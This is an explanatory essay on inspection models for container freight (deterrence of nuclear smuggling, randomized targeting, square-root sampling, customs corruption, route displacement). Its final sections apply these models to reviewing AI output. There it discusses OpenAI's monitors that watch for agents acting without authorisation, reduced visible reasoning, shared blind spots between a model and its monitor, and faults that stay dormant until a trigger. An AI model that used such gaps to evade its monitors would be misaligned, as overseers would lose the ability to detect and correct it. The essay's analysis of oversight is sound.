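Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011), in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, studied an attacker like the group in the last row of the table. In their two-player game, the US government first decides how many containers to inspect and whether to threaten retaliation, and then a smuggler who could obtain a nuclear weapon decides whether to make an attempt. They concluded that the United States would probably have to inspect every container to deter an attempt, unless it could credibly threaten severe retaliation, in which case inspecting only some containers might be enough.

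Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, give the model's formula and its best estimates. A weapon that gets through does $3 trillion of damage, which the model treats as the smuggler's gain. Acquiring and smuggling it costs up to $1 billion. Retaliation costs the smuggler $2.98 trillion after a successful attempt, and either nothing or $50 billion after a failed one. For a single weapon and inspections that never miss, the formula reduces to *G / (G + L)*. With a smuggling cost of $1 billion, it gives these results:

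| Retaliation the smuggler expects | *G* | *L* | Share of containers to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,999 billion | $1 billion | 99.97 percent |
| Only after a failed attempt | $2,999 billion | $51 billion | 98 percent |
| Only after a successful attempt | $19 billion | $1 billion | 95 percent |
| After either | $19 billion | $51 billion | 27 percent |

The government can leave most containers uninspected only in the last row. If inspections found only half of the weapons, the share it would have to inspect in that row would double to 54 percent, and no amount of inspection would be enough in the other three rows.

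The 27 percent figure depends on a small difference between two enormous guesses, so a small change in either can move it a lot. If retaliation after a successful attack cost the smuggler $2.9 trillion instead of $2.98 trillion, the required share would rise to 66 percent. If it cost $3 trillion or more, the threat of retaliation alone would deter the smuggler and the government would not need to inspect anything. Haphuriwat and colleagues found that their general conclusions held when they varied the estimates, but the model is not reliable enough to set an exact inspection rate.

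Shan and Zhuang examined whether the smuggler would believe the threat of retaliation by adding a third stage to the model, in which the government decides whether to retaliate. It does so only if retaliation costs less than the damage to its reputation from backing down plus any reward from the public for keeping its word. If the smuggler expects the government to back down after a successful attack, the threat doesn't deter him, and the share of containers that must be inspected returns to nearly 100 percent.

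It is also unclear whom the government would punish. A terrorist group may have no territory, and some of its members may be willing to die. Shan and Zhuang reply that the group's leaders and any state that supplied the weapon still have something to lose, and that debris from the explosion could reveal the material's source. They cite the US attack on Afghanistan in October 2001 as an example of retaliation. That example is good evidence that the United States would carry out such a threat, but weaker evidence that the threat deters, since the prospect of retaliation had not prevented the attack to which the United States was responding.

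Heavy inspection does well in the model partly because the smuggler always acts when an attempt is worthwhile. At the model's estimate of $30 per inspection, checking all 12 million containers would cost $360 million a year, which is tiny compared with a certain loss of $3 trillion. The break-even calculations for full scanning were less clear-cut because they allowed for the possibility of decades without an attempt.

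### Dividing inspections between containers

Unlike the smuggler in that model, the terrorists in Bakshi and Gans's (2010) *Securing the Containerized Supply Chain* can choose a container that officers are less likely to inspect. In their game, CBP moves first, setting how often and how carefully it inspects different containers at US ports. Trading firms then decide whether to join CTPAT, CBP's trusted-company programme. Finally, terrorists pick the container that gives them the best prospects.

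The model assumes that terrorists can mount at most one such attack a year and that they gain whatever the United States loses. They gain something even if CBP finds the weapon, because the discovery could disrupt the port. CBP cannot inspect everything thoroughly, since firms will accept only a limited cost from delays. The model also assumes that CBP's risk score accurately measures the chance that a weapon in each container would pass the first round of checks.

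Under these assumptions, CBP should make every container it inspects equally attractive to terrorists. If one group of containers offered better odds than the rest, they would choose from that group, and CBP could improve security by moving inspections there from the others. Let *x* be the chance that a weapon passes the first checks, *t* the highest overall chance of success that CBP will leave open, and *m* the chance that a careful inspection misses the weapon. CBP should inspect a share (1 − *t/x*) / (1 − *m*) of containers with that value of *x*, and none where *x* is already below *t*. This example sets *t* and *m* to 20 percent:

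| Chance of passing the first checks | Share CBP inspects carefully | Chance of getting through both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | None | 10 percent |
| 40 percent | 62.5 percent | 20 percent |
| 80 percent | 94 percent | 20 percent |
| 100 percent | All | 20 percent |

The best policy therefore combines targeting with random selection. A container's risk score sets its odds of inspection, and a lottery decides which containers officers inspect. A fixed rule weakens as people learn which shipments it selects, because they can try to keep theirs out of that group. Revelas and colleagues arrived at a similar lottery for insurance claims, but they used it to help a model learn, while here the purpose is to keep terrorists from finding an easy choice.

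CBP sorts shipments into risk bands rather than using the model's lottery. Officers' own searches and random selections make the differences in inspection between bands less sharp, but the lottery would do so more systematically.

The result's main weakness is that it relies on the score to rank containers precisely. CBP's published accuracy rates, though old, give little reason to think it can. If the score rates a dangerous group of containers as safe, the policy leaves that group uninspected, and the odds are not actually equal. Examining a few containers at every score would limit the damage from such an error.

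Bakshi and Gans did not recommend a single inspection rate, because nobody could supply good estimates for the model. At the time, CBP inspected about 5 or 6 percent of containers from firms outside CTPAT. Bakshi and Gans's numerical examples suggested that the best rate for these firms could be much higher, though not necessarily close to 100 percent.

### Checking the same people repeatedly

The attacker in these games tries once, but some travellers and firms cross the border every week, so officers have many chances to find a persistent smuggler. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) shows how to divide checks among people when a checkpoint keeps no record of whom it has already cleared.

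Suppose exactly one person in a group is guilty, and person *i* is guilty with a known probability *pᵢ*. Each check picks one person at random, choosing person *i* with probability *qᵢ*, and always detects the guilty person if it picks them. If person *i* is guilty, it takes 1/*qᵢ* checks on average to find them, or four checks if their chance of selection is one in four. Weighting these averages by *pᵢ* gives the overall average, the sum of *pᵢ/qᵢ*.

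A small increase in *qᵢ* lowers this sum by *pᵢ/qᵢ²* per unit. If this figure were larger for one person than for another, moving some checks from the second to the first would lower the sum. The sum is therefore smallest when the figure is the same for everyone, which makes *qᵢ* proportional to the square root of *pᵢ*.

If Ann has a prior of 0.9 and Ben 0.1, the square roots of their priors are about 0.95 and 0.32. That is a ratio of three to one, so Ann should get 75 percent of the checks and Ben 25 percent.

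| Policy | Checks on Ann | Checks on Ben | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 percent | 50 percent | 0.9/0.5 + 0.1/0.5 = 2 |
| In proportion to suspicion | 90 percent | 10 percent | 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2 |
| By square root of suspicion | 75 percent | 25 percent | 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 |

Checking people in proportion to suspicion does no better than ignoring suspicion, and Press showed that this holds for a group of any size. If Ann is innocent, a checkpoint using proportional checks keeps searching her and takes ten checks on average to find Ben. The square-root policy still checks Ann most often, but wastes fewer checks on her if she is innocent.

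*Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) also covers checks that can miss the guilty person. If a check of person *i* succeeds with probability *sᵢ*, the best rate is proportional to the square root of *pᵢ/sᵢ*. For example, if a check always works on Ann but finds evidence on Ben only one time in four, Ben's share of the checks should rise from 25 to 40 percent, because the checkpoint needs more attempts to find him if he is guilty.

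The square-root rule depends heavily on officers not remembering whom they have already checked. If they could remember clearing Ann, they would check her first and Ben second, and need only 1.1 checks on average. Hoogstrate and Klaassen give the search for an illegal container on an arriving ship as an example of their general problem. But if an informant reported that exactly one container on the ship held drugs, officers could list the containers and check them from most to least suspicious, which would be faster than following the square-root rule.

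It is also the wrong rule for a bomb. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that Press had minimised the average time to catch a terrorist, when security officers need to stop him before his only attack. With one chance and a fixed number of checks, they should check the people with the highest priors. Meng illustrated this with 880 people, one of them a terrorist, and enough staff to check 220:

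| Policy | Chance that the terrorist gets through |
|---|---|
| Check everyone at the same rate | 75 percent |
| Check by square root of suspicion | 34 percent |
| Check the 220 most suspicious | 15 percent |

Most containers resemble Meng's case more than Press's. A shipment arrives once, CBP records the result of any examination, and if a weapon gets through, officers may not have another chance to stop it. The square-root rule comes closest to fitting a firm that smuggles occasionally, if officers ignore what they found in its earlier shipments. But the rule also assumes that the firm's prior stays the same, although a clean search may be a reason to trust the firm more.

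Meng's ranking works only as long as the priors are correct and do not change. It never selects the other 660 people for a check, and Meng acknowledged that terrorists might exploit any policy that treats people differently. The lottery that Bakshi and Gans propose gives up some of the benefit of ranking to guard against such exploitation.

### Trusted firms and corrupt officials

A trusted-company programme such as CTPAT deliberately gives some shippers lower odds of inspection. In Bakshi and Gans's model, this can reduce the expected damage from terrorism with the same number of inspectors and without raising any firm's costs. Firms that can improve their security cheaply join to avoid delays, which makes their cargo safer and lets CBP spend more time on the rest.

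The benefit depends on members doing what they promised, but a firm can join, skip the security work and still get faster treatment. CBP must therefore audit members, and the deterrence threshold applies to them as well. If the penalty for cheating equals the benefit of membership (*G* = *L*), CBP must audit each member with a probability of 50 percent a year. If the penalty is twice the benefit, one third is enough. When Bakshi and Gans wrote, CBP planned to revalidate members once every three years, which would have matched the model only with the heavier penalty. They noted that their model counted fewer inspections as the only benefit of membership, which may have made their audit rate too high.

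Joining the programme did not reliably reduce inspections. Bakshi and Gans cite a University of Virginia survey in which 35 percent of importers said CBP inspected them less often after they joined, 44 percent saw no change and 7 percent reported more inspections. CBP had increased inspections overall since 2001, so some members who saw no change may still have been inspected less than they would have been outside the programme. But expulsion is a weaker penalty for a firm that sees no advantage in membership.

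In the model, CBP may want to inspect some of the riskiest cargo from non-members more often than security requires, because the extra delay pushes other firms to join. Membership also falls in the model when CBP gets more inspectors or better machines, because CBP can then check more cargo itself and has less need for firms to do security work.

A case from the land border shows why trusted status should not exempt anyone from checks. Travellers who pass a background check can use faster lanes at some crossings. At Calexico, California, an X-ray portal scanned a car in one of these lanes before it reached the inspection booth. The officer reading the image noticed something unusual, and a search found about 200 pounds of methamphetamine, CBP officials told GAO. Without the image, the officer at the booth might have had no reason to stop the car. One seizure doesn't show how often this happens,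 and a driver may not know what is in the car.

Corrupt officials are a harder problem, because a bribed inspector can reduce the chance of capture to almost nothing however many shipments customs selects. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes, Raballand and Rijkers, 2023) examines this at Madagascar's main port, where official rules required customs to assign import declarations to inspectors at random. The paper compares the actual assignments with what chance would produce and finds that someone had been manipulating them. The manipulated declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud in them.

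The losses came to about 3 percent of all taxes collected, and a small number of inspectors and brokers accounted for most of them. When a third party took over assigning declarations to inspectors, the old pattern stopped, but a new kind of manipulation appeared and the corruption returned. Random selection therefore depends on the honesty of the people who run it. It still gave the researchers a clear standard to test against, because the same pattern would have been much harder to distinguish from ordinary practice if managers had been free to assign declarations by judgement.

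Scanning every container would not remove this risk, since an officer can ignore an image as easily as a declaration. But stored images make it easier to check the officer's work. A second officer elsewhere can review a random sample of the images the first one cleared, without delaying any cargo.

### When smugglers go elsewhere

All these thresholds assume that a smuggler who gives up on containers stops smuggling. If he can earn an average profit of *A* by another route, he will switch when the chance of capture in a container exceeds *(G − A) / (G + L)*, which is lower than the threshold for giving up. The invented trafficker who gains $10 million or loses $1 million would stop smuggling at a 91 percent chance of capture. If another route would earn him $8 million per load, an 18 percent chance is enough to make him switch.

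An inspection policy can therefore clear drugs from a port without reducing the amount that reaches users. Switching routes would still lower the trafficker's average profit from $9.45 million to $8 million per load if his chance of capture had been 5 percent. The public gains more if police catch more on the new route, and loses if nobody watches it.

The nuclear models also leave out other routes. In Haphuriwat and colleagues' model, the smuggler either uses a container or makes no attempt, so the model cannot show how inspecting every container would affect smuggling by other routes. The National Academies concluded that the United States needs strong efforts against smuggling both within the legal trade system and along old and new routes outside it. Spending to make containers very safe may do little to reduce the risk if a weapon could come another way.

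Europe's two largest container ports show how hard it is to recognise displacement. Belgian customs seized about 116 tonnes of cocaine at Antwerp in 2023 and about 44 tonnes in 2024. Over the same period, Dutch customs' nationwide cocaine seizures, most of them at Rotterdam, fell from about 60 tonnes to about 38. Both countries had been tightening port security, so the declines could mean that traffickers had moved elsewhere.

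But the amount seized depends on how much cocaine arrives and what share officers find. Seizures would also fall if traffickers sent the same amount but hid it better, or if officers searched less effectively. The European Union Drugs Agency reports that cocaine remained widely available in Europe, so a large fall in total supply is unlikely. The agency has also warned that traffickers are using smaller ports more. This is consistent with displacement, but it doesn't show how much of the missing cocaine went through those ports.

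Yearly random samples of containers at Antwerp and at smaller ports could show whether cocaine smuggling was shifting from Antwerp to the smaller ports, provided cocaine was common enough to appear in the samples. The samples would not detect cocaine that smugglers had switched from containers to other kinds of transport.

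## What does the case show about reviewing AI-produced work?

A company that uses AI to write code or reports has a problem much like CBP's. The AI produces more work than the staff can read, and although most of it is sound, the bad pieces often look like the good ones at first glance. The company can have people read a selection, have machines check everything, or accept less work.

### From the manifest to the finished work

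The stages of a cargo check have rough equivalents in AI-produced work. The analogy below comes from neither CBP nor an AI company.

| At the border | In AI-produced work |
|---|---|
| Manifest and security filing | Data about the task, such as which model did it, who asked for it and which systems it could change |
| Risk score | A prediction of how likely each piece of work is to cause harm |
| Radiation detector | An automatic test for one kind of fault, such as whether a program runs |
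| Imaging | An automated monitor that reads the whole output, and sometimes the steps that led to it |
| Opening the container | An expert who reads the work closely and checks its claims |
| "Do not load" order | A block on the work before anyone uses it |

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, rewrites part of a shop's payment software. The task data show that the change affects payments, which justifies a closer look. A monitor reads the code and detects that it no longer checks whether a card has expired. An expert then runs the code and finds that it charges some customers twice. As with cargo, each check takes more work than the last and reveals more.

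The analogy is weakest at the top of the table. CBP relies on what importers and carriers declare, while a company's own systems can record which model did a task and what it was told to do. A score for AI work can also be based partly on the work itself, so the equivalents of screening and imaging may be a single step.

### Ten thousand outputs and 400 readings

Suppose a company's AI systems produce 10,000 outputs a day, 100 of them flawed, and its reviewers can read 400. If the reviewers spot every flaw in what they read, the number they catch depends entirely on how they choose which outputs to read.

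| How reviewers choose | Flaws found | Flaws missed | Readings that find a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 96 | 1 percent |
| By a score 1.75 times better than chance | 7 | 93 | 1.75 percent |
| By a score ten times better than chance | 40 | 60 | 10 percent |
| By a perfect score | 100 | 0 | 25 percent |

CBP's published accuracy rates imply the ratio of 1.75. A score that weak is still useful, since reviewers choosing at random would need 700 readings to find seven flaws. They would need 4,000 readings to match the score that is ten times better than chance, and would still miss 60 flawed outputs a day.

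Real reviewers also overlook some flaws. If they recognised 80 percent of the flaws in the outputs they checked, they would find 32 with the better score, instead of the 40 that perfect reviewers would find. The better score might also help them concentrate, because one in ten of the outputs they checked would be flawed instead of one in a hundred, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common.

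The reviewers could use 40 of their 400 daily readings on a random sample of the outputs that the score ranks low. With the better score, they would then find nearly four fewer flaws a day. But over 250 working days they would read 10,000 random outputs and find about 66 flaws, enough to estimate the number of flaws among the low-ranked outputs to within about a quarter.

The table counts every flaw equally, although a clumsy sentence matters less than a security flaw. A company could rank outputs by expected harm, as the customs model DATE does by predicting lost revenue as well as the chance of fraud.

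### Risk scores for computer code

Meta already ranks computer code in this way. Its Diff Risk Score predicts how likely a proposed code change (a "diff") is to cause a serious fault in a live product. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes how Meta's engineers developed it. They wanted the share of severe faults it caught to be much larger than the share of changes it held back. They trained several kinds of model on past changes that had caused such faults, and compared them at different levels of caution. Language models caught between 1.05 and 1.52 times as many severe faults as Meta's existing, simpler statistical model.

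By August 2025, a version of Meta's language model, Llama, produced the score by assessing both the code and data about the change, according to Meta (2025). To do the same, CBP would have to combine a container's manifest with an X-ray image of it.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) gives an example of the performance Meta aims for, in which a risk score flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. That would be six times as many as random flagging would catch. A score like that would flag 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs, including 60 of the 100 flawed ones. If reviewers read the 400 it ranked highest, they should find at least 24 flawed outputs, as long as those 400 were at least as likely to be flawed as the other 600.

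The score would not flag the remaining 40 percent of harmful changes. A company may accept that for faults it can quickly reverse, such as a feature that stops working for an hour. It is a poor standard for a change that could leak customers' records, because the company cannot undo a leak.

Meta also uses the score in RADAR, a system that automates the review of low-risk changes. A change qualifies only if its score is low enough, and the limit depends on where the change came from:

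| Source of the change | Changes that can qualify |
|---|---|
| Approved AI or bot procedures, called runbooks | The lowest-risk 50 percent |
| Other AI and bot sources | The lowest-risk 20 percent |
| People | The lowest-risk 5 percent, by default |

These limits show that Meta is willing to automate the review of far more machine-written changes than human ones. This is probably because an approved runbook covers a narrow, repeated kind of change, so its results are easier to predict than a person's work. The limits do not give the share of AI-written code that people review, because RADAR applies the score at more than one stage and each part of Meta can set its own limits.

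An approved runbook gets lighter checks for the same reason a CTPAT member does. It also has the same weakness, because a fault that enters an approved procedure faces lighter checks too, and could be repeated in every change made with the runbook.

Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, has developed a different kind of score. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model that uses only the code change, without data on the developer or past changes. This prevents the model from favouring trusted developers, but also from learning that a certain team often breaks things.

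The researchers scored the model with F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of risky changes a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The model scored 0.846 on Prime Video's changes and 0.771 on a public collection. Those results are good, but F1 depends partly on how common risky changes are in the test data, so it doesn't directly measure how many times better than chance the model is. The researchers had not yet run the model silently during live events to compare its predictions with what happened.

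### Monitors that read every run

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for AI agents acting against their instructions or without authorisation. The company now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

The system has four automated layers, followed by a human response. *Activation probes* look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes internally as it works. A second model then reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent looks into it further, and an automated investigation follows. The order suggests that each layer passes on only the cases that need more work, much as an officer reads an X-ray image before deciding whether to open a container.

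*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reported that OpenAI had used an earlier version of the monitor to check tens of millions of agent runs in five months. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity for people to review, and none at the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, or no more than one for every 20,000 runs. A small team could handle that number, but not the hundreds of false alarms a day that imaging every container could produce.

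A monitor that missed nearly everything would raise few alerts, so a low number of alerts does not show that the monitor catches most problems. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. The simulated attacks resemble the mock shipments CBP ran through its targeting software. The audits could serve the same purpose as CBP's random examinations if they include runs the monitors have cleared.

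Monitoring every run also does not mean checking that all the work is correct. An agent can follow its instructions and still get a calculation wrong, and a monitor that looks for unauthorised behaviour would not normally flag the error. CBP's claim to review 100 percent of cargo caused a similar confusion. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests and adversarial audits as well as monitoring, and discusses the shortcomings of each approach.

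A monitor that did look for ordinary flaws could greatly improve the results in the 10,000-output example. Suppose it flagged 80 of the 100 flawed outputs and 2 percent of the 9,900 sound ones, for a total of 278. The reviewers could read all of these, find the 80 flawed outputs and still have time to read a random sample of 122 others.

If the monitor wrongly flagged 5 percent of the sound outputs instead, it would flag 575 outputs in total, more than the reviewers could read. If they chose 400 of those at random, they would find about 56 flaws. So even when a machine checks every output, the reviewers' time limits how many flaws they find, and a small rise in false alarms can undo much of the benefit.

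### Limiting the flow

The reviewers in the example could read every output only if they persuaded the company to produce 400 a day instead of 10,000. Customs services rarely consider limiting volume this way, because their job is to let trade through. The research repository arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal publication, has chosen a milder limit.

Volunteer moderators check the papers submitted to arXiv. Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). They then about doubled again in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

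The time needed to write a paper used to limit how many one person could submit, and moderators stepped in only when someone went far beyond that. AI removed that limit, so from October 1, 2026, arXiv allowed each submitter at most two papers a month. Boboris called the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

It had already tried narrower measures (Gault 2026). About a year earlier it had stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, whereas an academic email address had been enough before. In May it announced one-year bans for researchers who submit low-quality AI-written papers. Such a ban should deter a scientist with a reputation to protect, as a heavy fine deters an established importer, but it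 would do little to deter someone who can return under another name.

The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks. This supports capping submissions per person rather than in total, because a total cap would also shut out scientists who submit one paper a year.

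Submissions to arXiv still rose despite its cap on submissions per person, reaching a record 42,152 in October, 4 percent more than in September (Jones, 2026, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*). If arXiv enforced the cap without exceptions, at least 21,000 different people submitted papers that month. A cap on each person does not limit the total when so many people submit.

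Co-authors can also take turns submitting papers. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expected large collaborations to get around it this way. This is a form of displacement, but it is harmless if the papers are good.

One month's total is weak evidence that the cap failed. Submissions might have risen further without it. Its purpose was to save moderators' time, and if a few prolific authors now send in two papers each instead of twenty, moderators may have less bad work to read even though the total is higher. The number of support tickets and the delay to good papers would be better measures.

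Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers have. She argues that a researcher with AI tools may get from a question to a result in days, and that the work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. She also points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. That rule penalises honest mistakes, but it also discourages authors from using one of their two places on a weak paper. Her broader point is sound, because the cap holds back an author's third paper even when it is good.

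At least one software company has moved in the opposite direction. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed large company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. It used to ban all changes during important sales periods such as the holidays. These "code freezes" lowered the risk of outages but held up developers' work, so the company replaced them with a system that manages the risk of changes. Meta likewise credits its risk score with helping to end major code freezes. The unnamed company may be Meta, so the two accounts may describe the same case.

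The companies have a big advantage over arXiv because they can train a score on records of which changes caused outages. Dull or misleading papers don't cause outages, so moderators would have to agree on what makes a paper bad and label many examples before they could train a score to detect one. Until then, a cap is easier to apply, and authors can at least see how it works.

### Where cargo is a poor guide

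Checking text by machine is much cheaper than scanning containers. An AI company needs no cranes, land or truck lanes to read its agents' work, and it needs no foreign government's permission because the work takes place on computers it owns or rents. It can also check the work before anyone uses it, which was the aim of the 2007 mandate for cargo. These are strong reasons to have machines review everything, but much weaker reasons to have experts do so, because experts' time is still scarce.

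The advantage is smaller for organisations that receive AI work from outside. Moderators at arXiv can read a paper but cannot see the prompts, failed attempts and discarded results behind it. Activation probes work only for people with access to the model's internals. Even developers may have less to examine than before. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra appeared to do less of its thinking "out loud" than earlier models. A monitor can then cover every run but reveal less about each one, just as an old gamma-ray machine can scan a whole train but show little of what is inside dense cargo.

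A second difference is that copies of one model can share a fault. Smugglers work separately, so finding cocaine in one container usually reveals little about another gang's methods. But suppose all 100 flawed outputs in the example had the same cause, such as a model always converting a certain unit wrongly. Reviewers who read 400 outputs at random would have a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one of the flawed outputs on the first day. They could then have a machine search the other 9,600 outputs for the same mistake, and correct its cause.

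This is a reason to read a sample rather than everything when faults are common, but sampling works badly for rare faults. If a fault appeared in one output in 100,000, the company would produce one bad output every ten days, and the reviewers would take about 250 days on average to find one. Some faults may also lie dormant until a particular date or event, then appear in every copy at once. Sampling beforehand would not reveal them, so the company would need a monitor that checks every output and can stop the work quickly.

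A language model that monitors another may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, especially if both learned from similar data. An X-ray machine's errors are not linked to a smuggler's in this way. Suppose the model and its monitor each overlook 20 percent of the flaws in the model's work. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent of the flaws get past both. If they overlook the same flaws, the monitor catches nothing new and 20 percent get through.

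CBP has a similar weakness because it uses one set of scoring rules at every port. For AI work, the risk of shared blind spots weakens the case for relying on full machine review. It is also a reason to have people read a selection of outputs, including some the monitor has cleared. A monitor from another developer could also help, but only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

Finally, a company can safely rely more on targeted review where errors appear quickly and do limited damage. A code change that crashes a website produces a record of the fault whether or not anyone reviewed the change. Meta can therefore learn from mistakes that its reviewers missed, while CBP learns little about the containers it does not examine. Companies can also release a change to a small group of users first, a practice called canary deployment, and withdraw it if something breaks. CBP has no similar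 way to limit the damage from a bomb it fails to detect.

An error that stays hidden is closer to the cargo problem. An AI-written summary of a patient's records might leave out an allergy, and nobody would notice unless a doctor prescribed the wrong drug. A risk score trained on known incidents would not reflect the many summaries with the same omission that had not yet hurt anyone. The case for expert review of every summary is strong if a single such error could be fatal. If the likely harm is small, experts can check a random sample against the original records to estimate how often the errors occur.
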